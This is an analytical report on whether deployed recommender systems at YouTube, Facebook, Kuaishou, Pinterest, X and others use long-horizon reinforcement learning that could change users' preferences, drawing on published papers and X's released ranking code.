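Roose reported the talk that June in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019). He wrote that YouTube's earlier neural-network recommender tended to pigeonhole people, who eventually got bored, and that Google's researchers wondered whether steering them to other parts of the site would keep them watching longer. Chen called the new system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had increased sitewide views by nearly 1%. She also said it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content.

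After seeing a recording, a YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company had added reinforcement learning to its recommender. He disputed that it was the most successful change in two years, and said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by countering the system's bias towards popular videos.

The confirmation is valuable because it came from the company in answer to a direct question, not from researchers presenting their own work. But the spokesman mentioned only the more innocuous of the design's two purposes, countering popularity bias. Correcting for the old recommenders' choices does counter that bias, and it nearly tripled the proportion of nominations from outside the top ranks. Chen and colleagues also say they want to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction, and they credit each video with hours of later activity.

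Roose's description of the system as "a kind of long-term addiction machine" goes too far in the other direction. Four to ten hours is not long-term as readers would have understood it. Nothing in the published reward is specific to broader tastes, so broadening someone's interests would increase the reward only if it led to more activity the same day. The reported 1% rise in views also doesn't quite match the paper, in which viewing time rose by 0.85% and the number of videos viewed fell slightly. "Views" may be a mistake for viewing time, or Chen may have meant another launch.

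Chen's remark about "a different state" comes closest to an insider saying that RL changes YouTube's users. In RL, however, a state is the system's summary of the user, which changes whenever someone watches something unfamiliar. A person who tries a woodworking video because YouTube suggested it has moved to a different state, even if their tastes are the same. The remark shows that the designers wanted the system to lead people to unfamiliar kinds of videos, but neither the paper nor the article has data on whether this changed what people liked.

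It is unclear how long the system stayed in use. *Δ-OPE* (2024), a paper on evaluating recommendation policies from logged data, cites two later papers by Chen and other researchers. One, from 2021, is about improving "a REINFORCE recommender system", and the other, from 2022, is about a related RL method for recommenders. The work evidently continued for several years, but these titles don't establish what YouTube runs in 2026.

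### YouTube's test of a longer horizon

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), by a different Google team, introduced SlateQ, a method for estimating the long-term value of each item in a slate (a set of items shown together). This is closer to what the critics fear. Treating every possible slate as a separate action quickly becomes unmanageable, since even 20 items make 1,140 different slates of three. SlateQ assumes that a user picks at most one item from a slate and that the items not picked have no effect. It can therefore learn a value for each item separately and combine those values using the chance that the user clicks each one.

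On YouTube, the team put this estimate into the ranker, which has far more control over what people see than a single candidate generator does. The existing ranker combined several predictions, one of which was immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that one with a prediction of cumulative engagement and kept the rest. They trained the new prediction on pairs of consecutive visits to YouTube's start page. For a clicked video, the training target was

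engagement now + expected long-term value of what the user would click at the next visit.

Since the second term is a prediction of long-term value, credit can pass back through a series of visits. The researchers capped each series at N days and discounted rewards by the time that had passed, so that engagement at time t₂ counted γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) times as much as engagement at t₁. They did not publish N, γ or c. With invented values of γ = 0.9 and c = one day, engagement a week later would count 48% as much as immediate engagement, and a video that made someone more likely to return the next weekend would get substantial credit for it.

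The test lasted three weeks and covered a small fraction of users. Those who got the long-term version spent significantly more time engaged per session than those who got the existing ranker. The paper gives the size of the gain only in a graph and doesn't mention a full launch. The comparison is better than Chen and colleagues' for judging RL itself, because the new model had the same inputs and network structure as the myopic one and differed mainly in what it had learned to predict. An outsider with diagrams of the two networks would therefore have had trouble telling them apart.

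More engagement could result from manipulation or from better videos. In the team's simulation, the best RL version earned 174.6 units of engagement per session, compared with 166.3 for the myopic version and 159.2 for random choice. It recommended higher-quality items, with an average quality of −0.31 instead of about −0.55, because quality made sessions longer in that simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed instead rewarded polarisation, and its recommender learned to polarise users. The live test measured engagement, which doesn't show whether a recommender is polarising users or finding them better videos.

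### Facebook's notifications

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook had begun integrating RL recommenders, and they cite two papers from the company as support. One describes Horizon, a software platform for applying RL to Facebook's products. The other is *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control*, from 2020.

Rawat uses Horizon to illustrate what a company needs in order to run RL on a live product, with notifications as the example. For each candidate notification, the system chooses between sending it and dropping it. The reward is a weighted sum of business measures, such as the user's activity and interactions, minus a penalty for sending. A neural network estimates the long-run value Q of each choice, and the system sends the notification with probability

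σ(Q(send) − Q(drop)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two values are equal, the probability is one half. A separate controller keeps the total number of notifications near what the old system sent.

Facebook replaced a supervised system with an RL policy for some notifications, and Rawat reports that this raised activity and meaningful interactions but doesn't give the size of the gain. The policy first learned from the old system's records and did no better than that system in live comparisons, but it improved as it was retrained each day on the results of its own choices. Facebook used RL because the supervised system missed value that arrived long after a notification was sent. Horizon, Facebook's RL platform, also includes a check for whether a problem needs RL. A bandit is enough if the system's actions don't affect anything about the user that predicts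 reward.

The Facebook papers are good evidence that the company used RL on live users and cared about delayed effects. But Kasirzadeh and Evans cite them for a claim about systems that choose what people read, and they are poor evidence for that. The notification system might have led people to check the app more often, which would be worrying, but it did not choose between left-wing and right-wing items. Better evidence was available by the time the final version of their paper was published in 2023. Both YouTube papers describe using RL to choose videos for real people, but it cites neither.

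Carroll (2023) wrote in the abstract of a March talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, that many recommenders "have switched to optimize long-term engagement metrics" through methods such as RL, but didn't name a platform. Carroll was more cautious in a paper with Chan and others that year. The claim in the abstract may be true, since companies can pursue long-term measures in several ways, but readers can't check it without knowing which recommenders it refers to.

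### Kuaishou, Taobao and advertising

Kuaishou's researchers describe a reward that goes further than Google's. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), Cai and colleagues train a recommender to shorten the time between a user's visits to the app. They used RL because no single video brings a user back, and RL can spread the credit for a return visit over the many recommendations before it. They say that Kuaishou has fully launched the method.

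A companion paper from the same year, *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, describes a method for handling conflicting goals. The first stage trains a separate policy for each secondary response, such as likes and shares. The second trains a policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first-stage policies, so that watch time doesn't grow at the expense of the secondary responses. Cai and colleagues report a full launch of this method too.

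The retention system is the closest match in the public record to the recommender in Russell's argument. It served real people, and its reward depended on what they did after closing the app. The reward doesn't show how the system brought them back, because it is the same whether a feed shortens the gap between visits by being good, by forming a habit, or by changing what people want to watch. Kuaishou has since built recommenders, beginning with OneRec, that generate their suggestions with large neural networks and use RL differently.

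Other companies have used RL to plan for something other than the user. Rawat describes a system that Ji and colleagues (2021) tested on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, to help new products find buyers. Its state is the product's history, not the shopper's. Once a day it scores each product's likely future value, and the live ranker combines that score with the usual click prediction. In a one-week test that began on January 26, 2021, page views of new products rose by 8.67% and the value of their sales by 18.03%. The discount factor was 0.5 per day, so a sale a week later counted for less than 1% of its value. This is an RL recommender by any ordinary definition, but changing a shopper's tastes would do little to increase its reward, because it doesn't keep track of shoppers.

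Meta's advertising system has a longer horizon. Advertisers let Meta bid for them in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see, and Korenkevych and colleagues (2023) used RL to improve the bidding formula. Their discount factor was 0.9998 per minute, so a result a day later counts for about 75% of its value, and one a week later for about 13%. But the system plans how to spend a campaign's budget, and it treats each campaign as a separate problem. In two week-long tests, each covering about 50 billion advertisements shown, it raised Meta's measure of performance by 0.17% and 0.16%.

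Meta's engineers discarded the neural networks after training and kept only a couple of dozen numbers, the improved settings for the existing formula. Someone reading the live bidding code would have found an ordinary formula and no sign that reinforcement learning had produced those numbers.

### What counts as evidence of a deployment

Rawat proposes that a paper claiming a real deployment should document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how the company measured its effects. Few papers document all of this. Many papers labeled "real-world" report only results from simulators or old data. For example, Rawat cites a paper on advertising auctions that claims industrial deployment but reports only results on recorded datasets. A company affiliation doesn't prove deployment either, since a company's researchers may test a recommender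 only offline, as Matveev and colleagues did.

Applied to the systems above, this standard gives a mixed picture:

| System | What the learner controlled | Test or launch | Measured effect | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE | One of many candidate generators | Launched | Viewing time +0.85% from one improvement | 2018 paper; confirmed in 2019 |
| YouTube, SlateQ | One part of the ranker's score | Three-week test on a small share of users | Significant gain in engagement time | 2019 |
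| Facebook, Horizon | Whether to send a notification | Launched for some notifications | More activity and interactions | 2018 |
| Kuaishou, retention | Recommendation of short videos | Launched | Shorter gaps between visits | 2023 |
| Taobao, new products | A daily score for each product | One-week test | New products' page views +8.67%, sales +18.03% | 2021 |
| Meta, advertising | Settings of a bidding formula | Two one-week tests in production | Performance +0.17% and +0.16% | 2023 |

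YouTube's REINFORCE system does best on the first two requirements and on measurement. Its safeguards are mostly technical. The engineers capped the ratio. They also drew the random picks only from videos that the model already rated highly, because purely random ones would have produced inappropriate recommendations. Rawat notes that the paper reports no explicit checks on safety, quality or diversity. Neither this paper nor the SlateQ paper reports any attempt to find out whether users' tastes changed.

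That omission points to a weakness in the standard, at least for someone worried about manipulation. Rawat wants to know whether RL reached production and whether it worked. A paper could meet all four requirements without disclosing the reward or the planning horizon, and any incentive to change users depends on both. The SlateQ paper does not disclose the length of its horizon in days, and the REINFORCE paper gives its horizon in hours but not what earned the reward.

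Readers also need the original papers, because even a careful survey like Rawat's can get a detail wrong. One passage says that YouTube logs the probability with which it shows each recommendation. Chen and colleagues say that they couldn't log it, because they did not control many of the other recommenders, and that they trained a second model to estimate it. Rawat explains this correctly elsewhere in the same chapter. Brief citations in papers on ethics or safety need even more checking than a specialist survey does.

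### What companies leave out

More companies have probably tried RL in recommenders than the public record shows, and it has probably worked less well than the record suggests, because companies have little reason to announce failed projects. A company may also publish a paper because it has moved on from the method and no longer considers it worth keeping secret. Other papers may describe a component that did well in a three-week test but went no further.

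Outsiders can seldom repeat the companies' experiments. Kim and Lee (2026) observe in *WATCHLENS* that teams at YouTube, Kuaishou and TikTok routinely run live experiments, while academics without such platforms rely almost entirely on recorded data. Their software lets researchers test video recommenders on volunteers. In a trial with 30 students and a pool of 1,000 videos, recommending similar videos instead of a mixture raised median viewing per session from 700 to 1,079 seconds. Thirty people are enough to detect an effect that large, but would be too few to detect YouTube's 0.85% effect.

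A company that has published nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a company does or does not use RL in its recommender. Suppose also that 70% of companies using RL would publish nothing about it, and that companies not using it never publish a claim that they do. After hearing nothing from the company, the probability that it uses RL is

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 41%.

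Silence has lowered the estimate by only nine percentage points, so about four in ten such companies would be using RL. The assumption that 70% of RL users would stay silent is invented, and the result depends on it. The estimate falls to 33% if half of RL users would stay silent, but only to 49% if 95% would. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against RL use if companies are eager to publish than if they are secretive. For a system whose disclosure would embarrass the company, the higher rates of silence seem more realistic.

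A published deployment is far stronger evidence, but it weakens with age. If a company has a 15% chance each year of replacing a component (also an invented figure), the chance that a component from 2019 is still in use seven years later is about 32%. The company might also have replaced it with a more ambitious RL system. YouTube's 2019 confirmation therefore leaves a good deal of uncertainty about whether its recommender now uses RL more or less than it did then.

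Asking a company directly doesn't always help. According to Slashdot's *Research Shows Recommender Systems Can Use AI To Manipulate Our Preferences* (2022), a contributor's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, Google and Facebook had used RL in their recommenders but "didn't respond to questions". The summary doesn't specify the questions. The lack of a reply is very weak evidence of concealment, since large companies ignore many reporters' questions and both had already published papers on the subject. YouTube had answered Roose three years earlier, when he already had a recording of one of its researchers describing the system.

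## Do today's systems that use reinforcement learning plan ahead?

Judging by their published rewards, most of the RL recommenders that companies have described since 2025 do not plan ahead. The rewards measure how users respond to the current recommendations, not whether they come back next week with different tastes. Pinterest has trained recommenders on users' later behaviour, but without RL.

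### Recommenders that write out an item's code

A generative recommender produces an item's identifier as a short string of codes, one at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. Kuaishou's OneRec is a well-documented example. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says that each video has three codes, ordered from coarse to fine. Kuaishou derives the codes from the video's caption, speech and images, and from which other videos appeal to the same people, so similar videos tend to share their first code. As a hypothetical example, the first code might stand for cooking, the second for noodle dishes and the third for a small group of ramen videos.

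The model reads a user's history and gives a probability to each possible first code, then to each second code given the first, and so on:

P(video) = P(code 1) × P(code 2 | code 1) × P(code 3 | codes 1 and 2).

At each step, the model keeps the most promising partial strings, and at the end it looks up the videos that match the finished ones. Kuaishou's live system generates 512 candidates this way. One model does the work of the separate retrieval and ranking stages, at 10.6% of the old pipeline's running cost.

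This design made RL easier to use. A model that produces short strings of tokens works like a small language model, so engineers can borrow the RL methods that AI labs developed for chatbots. RL also addresses a weakness of ordinary training. A generative recommender first learns to predict which videos people watched in the past. An older recommender chose what those people saw, so the new model mostly learns to imitate the old one. With RL, the new model can pick videos that the older system never showed a user and learn from a score for each, without showing them to anyone.

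### How GRPO works

The method that most of these companies use or adapt is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes four steps:

1. The current model generates a group of candidate items for one user at one moment.
2. A reward model, which stands in for the user, gives each candidate a score *r*.
3. Each candidate's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
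4. Training raises the probability of candidates with positive advantages and lowers that of candidates with negative ones.

With four candidates and invented scores, the third step gives:

| Candidate | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.07 |
| Video 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| Video 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Video 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.60 |

The training objective discourages large changes to a candidate's probability in each update. If ρ is the candidate's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, if a video has a positive advantage and starts with a probability of 1%, raising that probability beyond 1.2% doesn't increase the objective. This works less well for candidates with negative advantages. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploration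 of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* that a few of these candidates can dominate training and make it unstable, and OneRec's engineers added an extra limit for the same reason.

GRPO compares things that a user might see at a single moment. Its formula includes no later state of the user and no discount factor, so a change in the user's tastes could affect training only if the reward model's score already took it into account.

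The reward model is usually a ranker. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese shopping site JD.com, calls production rankers "the widely adopted reward models". Xu and colleagues also tested how much better a ranker orders items than the generative model it is meant to improve. Among 50 candidates, the model placed the item the user went on to choose at position 15.8 on average, and the ranker placed it at 15.3. With 128 candidates, the ranker did slightly worse than the model. But in the 42% of cases where the model had ranked the right item low, the ranker moved it up by 11 places out of 50. Xu and colleagues therefore apply GRPO only where the model does poorly and the ranker seems reliable, which raised views of product pages by 0.43% in a live test.

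### What the deployed systems reward

The largest published deployments come from three Chinese companies. Kuaishou's engineers describe the successor to OneRec in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), and Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the company's advertising system, GR4AD, in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*. *GPR* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describes the system of the same name that Tencent uses to choose advertisements in Weixin Channels, the video section of its messaging app. *OxygenREC-v2* by Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describes the second version of JD.com's system, OxygenREC.

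| System | Latest published extent of use | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | About 25% of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds, June 2025 | Time in app +0.54% on Kuaishou and +1.24% on Kuaishou Lite |
| OneRec-V2 | Live tests on the same two apps, which have 400 million daily users | A further +0.47% and +0.74% |
| GR4AD | All of Kuaishou's advertising traffic, over 400 million users | Advertising revenue up to +4.2% |
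| GPR | Fully deployed for Weixin Channels advertising | Higher sales and conversion rates |
| OxygenREC-v2 | Tests on 5–20% of traffic in six parts of JD.com's site | Conversion rate +1.6% to +4.4% in five of the six |

These figures don't show what share each system serves now. Kuaishou does not appear to have updated the 25% figure since June 2025, and JD.com's percentages describe tests that lasted five to eight days.

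OneRec's main reward is the P-Score, a number produced by a neural network that predicts clicks, likes, long views and other responses. The engineers decide how much each response counts, and the network adjusts the score for each user. For RL training, the engineers pick 1% of users at random, generate 512 videos for each and score them all. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes an earlier version of OneRec that generated whole lists and used a reward model to produce examples of better and worse recommendations to learn from. A score for a whole list could in principle reflect how one video affects the response to the next, but only within that list.

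GR4AD's reward is the predicted revenue from showing an advertisement. RL accounts for a minority of the system's gain. A version with improved supervised training earned 2.80% more revenue than the older advertising system. Adding GRPO raised this to 3.21%, and adding Kuaishou's own method, which scores a ranked list instead of separate items, raised it to 3.86%. The supervised part of training also gives more weight to users with high "long-term advertising value". The system therefore learns more from lucrative users, but it is not rewarded for making users more lucrative.

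Tencent's GPR has many of the features that an outsider might take for signs of planning. It has a discount factor γ and a value function (a network that estimates future reward), and Zhang and colleagues write of connecting early choices to "long-term business outcomes". However, GPR plans over the successive codes of a single advertisement. When the system shows one advertisement per request, the episode ends when it chooses the last code, and most of the reward depends on what Tencent's ranking models predict for that advertisement. GPR also trains on simulated future requests, which the engineers generate as often as every two hours for active users. These requests keep the model up to date with what people have been watching, but do not reward it for changing what they watch.

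JD.com's first OxygenREC took its rewards from a separate ranking model. Tang and colleagues found that the recommender could raise its score without improving its recommendations, and that the different rewards conflicted. In the second version, the reward is a weighted share of codes that match what the user clicked, put in a basket or bought. This reward also uses a discount factor, but only to give more weight to the earlier, coarser codes.

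OxygenREC-v2 does use information about the future, but only during training. A copy of the model, called the teacher, is given some of what the user later clicked or bought, and the deployed model learns to imitate the teacher's choices from the user's history alone. This improves its predictions of what people already want, but it gives a recommendation no credit for causing a later purchase. The evidence for the RL stage is also weaker than the table suggests. Five of the six live tests covered changes to supervised training. In the sixth, which tested the RL stage, sales rose by 4.3% (p = 0.048) and the conversion rate did not change significantly.

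### Have other large platforms published similar systems?

American companies helped to develop generative recommenders. Xue and colleagues credit coarse-to-fine codes to TIGER, a model from Google researchers. Zhang and colleagues credit Meta's HSTU with bringing generative modelling into the older multi-stage design. Both models learn by predicting users' behaviour, not by RL. Tang and colleagues describe PinRec, Pinterest's generative system, as taking the desired kind of engagement as an input. This lets engineers steer the recommender towards a business goal without a reward model.

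Meta, Google and ByteDance, which developed TikTok, do not appear to have published accounts of a deployed generative recommender trained by RL. This is only weak evidence that they have none, especially in the case of Meta, which plans to merge language models with its recommenders.

### Agreement with a ranker, or long-term reward?

On-policy systems learn from candidates they generate themselves instead of from an older system's logs. In July 2026, Matveev and colleagues at VK wrote that on-policy deployments such as OneRec and OxygenREC "achieve consistency with the reward model (i.e., the ranker)" and do not optimise long-term reward. They said much the same of OneRec-Think, a related system that uses RL mostly to direct a language model's reasoning towards predicting the user's next interaction.

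The remark about rankers is right for GR4AD, GPR and the first versions of both systems, but not for the second versions. OneRec-V2 adds rewards based on how long real users watched a video, adjusted for the video's length. Kuaishou's engineers made this change partly because a recommender can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. OxygenREC-v2 dropped the reward model altogether.

The remark about long-term reward is better supported. All the rewards described above concern the user's response to the current recommendation, whether a model predicts that response or the user gives it. Pinterest's engineers, who have no stake in defending Kuaishou or JD.com, also wrote in 2026 that optimising retention remains difficult in end-to-end generative systems.

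Three details make this inconclusive. First, Kuaishou's published list of P-Score responses ends with an ellipsis. If one of the unlisted responses were "came back within seven days", GRPO would optimize for it without any change to the algorithm, and OneRec would have a horizon of a week. Its engineers present this flexibility as an advantage, since they can give the system a new goal by adding it to the reward.

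Kuaishou also reports that OneRec improved "7-day Lifetime", a measure of how much people use the app over a week. Kuaishou measured this in a test and did not use it as a training reward, but choosing between versions of OneRec by such results would add some of the long-term incentive that training leaves out.

OneRec-V2 also learns from users' responses to its own recommendations, and its engineers saw larger gains when they included this data. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, such feedback sometimes kept myopic training from producing myopic behavior. No published evidence shows this happening at Kuaishou, but there is less opportunity for it in a system that learns only from a fixed reward model.

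A short horizon also doesn't make a recommender harmless, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot experiments showed. A P-Score that predicts long views will favour compulsive viewing if that keeps a particular person watching.

### Pinterest's long-term aims without RL

Pinterest's users save images, called Pins, to their own profiles and often return to them. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, trained the site's recommender to encourage this. They worked on Related Pins, the suggestions below a Pin that someone has opened, which account for about half of Pinterest's traffic. The ranker there was an ordinary supervised one that predicted clicks, saves and similar responses, and they added one more prediction:

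score = (the usual weighted predictions) + *w* · P(the user saves this Pin and revisits it).

A revisit counted if the user saw the saved Pin again on the same day or tapped it within about a week. The engineers set *w* at 1.27 times the weight for a save.

Pinterest tested the new ranker from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved Pins within the week rose by 1.18% per user, total time on Pinterest by 0.39% and the number of active users by 0.1%. Pinterest then deployed the ranker.

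Jiang and colleagues chose not to use RL because a week of browsing can include thousands of recommendations, which they thought existing RL methods could not handle reliably. They knew of no RL system that optimized for return visits at Pinterest's scale. Their paper cites Kuaishou's retention system as a method for raising engagement within a session, although that system's reward depended on how soon people came back to the app.

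The example of items A and B from the start of this report shows why a supervised model can do the same job as long-horizon RL. In that example, a ranker trained to predict the next click showed A, although B led to more clicks later. Suppose engineers instead train it to predict discounted clicks over all three steps. If the logs contain enough cases of each item, it will predict about 1.50 for B and no more than 1.36 for A, and show B. In RL terms, it has estimated each item's long-run value if the existing recommender makes every later choice. Retraining on the new logs repeats the process, much as some RL methods alternate between estimating values and improving the policy.

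Pinterest's revisit label gives a weaker incentive than the one in this example because it counts only returns to the same Pin. A Pin that got someone interested in pottery would get no extra credit when they later opened other pottery Pins. It would get more credit if it was the sort of Pin that new potters come back to.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that, for each recommended Pin, adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots in the rest of the session, giving later actions less weight. This sum is the discounted return that RL maximises, but Pinterest trains supervised rankers to predict it. The engineers say they avoided the usual RL training because it is difficult to run across different parts of the site. On the home feed, this change increased sessions with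 at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Pinterest has since extended the approach to search, Related Pins and notifications.

The label covers only the current session, so the engineers had to consider longer-term effects themselves. They studied people who had barely used Pinterest for two weeks and looked for behaviour that preceded becoming a regular user, as about 4% of them did. Saving Pins and following one Pin to another were good signs, but skimming many topics was not. Longer sessions also preceded faster returns, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

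In one case the engineers had to correct a mistake that appeared only over time. They had penalised Pins that people opened and left within a second. This improved the home feed's overall figures at first, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The engineers shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the trend turned positive.

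Another of Wang and colleagues' rewards is closer to what critics of recommenders fear. It favours engagement with Pins unlike any of the user's established interests, because people with more uses for Pinterest tend to stay. The ranker counts such examples double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Pinterest used supervised training and a reward for an immediate response to try to broaden what people do on the site. The result may reflect interests that people already had, and few would object to a feed that introduces someone to gardening. Still, the example shows that engineers can aim a recommender at changing its users without giving it a long horizon.

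### Where each system belongs

The table sorts systems by their published rewards, leaving out those that plan over products or advertising budgets instead of users.

| | Reward for the response to the present recommendation | Reward for what users do later |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by RL | OneRec and OneRec-V2; GR4AD; GPR; both versions of OxygenREC | YouTube's REINFORCE system (hours); YouTube's SlateQ test (across visits); Kuaishou's retention system (until the next visit); VK's music recommender (rest of the session, tested offline only) |
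| Not trained by RL | Facebook's 2018 formula; Kuaishou's Reward Guided Decoding | Pinterest's revisit labels (about a week); Pinterest's session label (rest of the session) |

Reward Guided Decoding is a borderline case. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, and Kuaishou has deployed it. It leaves the generative model as it is and consults a reward model while the system is choosing each code, ranking the possible codes by

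log P(code) + *R*(code) ÷ β.

With β at 1, a code that is a third as probable as another ranks above it if its reward score is more than about 1.1 higher. Yang and colleagues show that this rule has the same objective as a common form of RL training, which maximises reward while staying close to the original model. Two recommenders could therefore optimise for the same reward in nearly the same way, even if only one was trained with RL.

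The right-hand column matters too, because the incentive to change users also depends on which later behaviour earns the reward. A return to the same Pin is a narrow target. The companies behind Kuaishou's retention system and GPR can both truthfully say that they use reinforcement learning, but only the first system has the incentive that worries critics. It earned its reward for any return to the app, whereas GPR's episode can end after a single advertisement.

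## What does X's published source code settle?

X's published source code shows how the platform's main feed turns predictions about a user into a ranking, including the numbers in the formula. It is less clear whether X trained the model that makes those predictions to account for anything users do later. Much of the answer should be in the model's training code, which X released in August 2026, but journalists and programmers who have described the release have focused mostly on the ranking formula.

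### Four releases

The company, then still called Twitter, first published part of its recommendation code, including the engagement weights, in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. The largest weight, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, so the formula already extended slightly beyond the user's own response to what someone else did next. Social Media Today calls the release a partial listing and says the company never updated it, though Narayanan saw the weights file change once.

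On 20 January 2026, X published the code of a new system built around Phoenix, a model that predicts how a user will respond to each post. X called the Phoenix part "example code" and said it was representative of the internal model apart from some optimisations for scale. Phoenix borrows its basic design from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released earlier. AI companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning (RL), but outsiders cannot tell from the shared design how X trained Phoenix. X withheld the engagement weights this time, "for security reasons" according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

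The May release included a small trained version of Phoenix, a sample collection of sports posts, and a program that runs retrieval and ranking together. In the README, which introduces the code, X (2026) says the small model has two layers and is about 3 GB. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called it "a toy" and said the live model was almost certainly ten times larger in every dimension. Outsiders could use the release to check how the parts fit together, but not to find out what the live feed would recommend.

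The 13 August release was much larger. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that it included the working engagement weights, the filtering rules, and the code that X uses to train and serve Phoenix. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the codebase grew 10- to 15-fold. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company.

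| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Feed code and engagement weights | Trained models, user data |
| 20 January 2026 | New feed code, example code for Phoenix | Engagement weights, trained model, training data |
| 15 May 2026 | Small trained model, program to run it, code for placing advertisements and classifying posts | Engagement weights, live model, training data |
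| 13 August 2026 | Engagement weights, training and serving code, filtering rules, synthetic data | Live model, real training data |

### How X scores a post

For each candidate post, Phoenix estimates the probability that this particular user will respond in each of many ways. The May README lists 15 responses, from likes to reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code written with the help of AI, counts about sixty, including quantities such as the number of seconds spent on the post. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, like the supervised rankers that Narayanan described in 2023. Antipov gives these weights from the August files:

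| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or send in a private message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix makes the following predictions for one user and one post, and every other prediction is zero:

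| Response | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Share by copied link | 0.002 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Report | 0.0001 | −234 | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | 0.1166 |

The user is fifty times as likely to like the post as to copy its link, yet the two actions contribute similar amounts to the score. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report takes away about a sixth of the positive score, and a chance of six in ten thousand would cancel it.

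After the August release, people divided 234, the size of the weight on reports, by 0.5, the weight on likes, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. The weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to counts of likes and reports that a post has already received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all.

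X then adjusts the score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, which would reduce the example to about 0.087. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. If the user and the author follow each other, X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for some original posts. In the example, that would more than double the score, to 0.2666, before the other adjustments. A further step spreads out similar posts.

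X can also help little-known authors by lifting one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed. The code includes an optional bandit for choosing this post, which is off by default. The bandit keeps a range of plausible like rates for each candidate, draws a random number from each range, and picks the post with the highest draw. A post that few people have seen has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is shown to more people. This is the closest thing to RL in either account of the August ranking code. It is myopic, because it explores which posts people like and doesn't choose posts for their effect on what people will like later.

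### Does Phoenix's training reward anything later?

If the predictions are what their names suggest, the scoring formula doesn't account for how showing a post affects what the user does later. The predicted follow comes closest to an exception, because following an author changes what the user sees for months. But the formula gives a predicted follow the same weight whether the user then reads all of that author's posts or stops using the app.

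The formula doesn't show how X trained the model that supplies the probabilities. YouTube's SlateQ test showed that a long-horizon ranker can look the same as a myopic one. X also designed Phoenix so that candidate posts can't affect one another's predictions. This prevents Phoenix from working out a sequence in which one post prepares the user for the next, but it doesn't rule out long-term planning, because SlateQ also valued each item separately and had a long horizon.

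Someone reading the training code would need to check four things:

- **The labels.** Phoenix might learn from whether the user replied to this post, or from something broader, such as how much the user did during the rest of the day.
- **The loss**, the quantity that training tries to make small. A discount factor, or a target that includes the model's own estimate of future value, would indicate a longer horizon.
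- **The weighting of examples.** Engineers can make a model learn more from recommendations that preceded heavy use.
- **Later stages of training.** RL can follow ordinary training, as it did in OneRec, so an ordinary loss in one program doesn't exclude a different one in the next.

For a model like Phoenix, the ordinary choice of loss would be binary cross-entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability of a like, and *y* is 1 when the user likes the post and 0 otherwise, the loss is

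−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

When *p* is 0.10, the loss is 2.30 if the user likes the post and 0.11 if not. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the predictions match how often people respond. If *y* records only the response to the post on screen, nothing that happens afterwards affects the loss.

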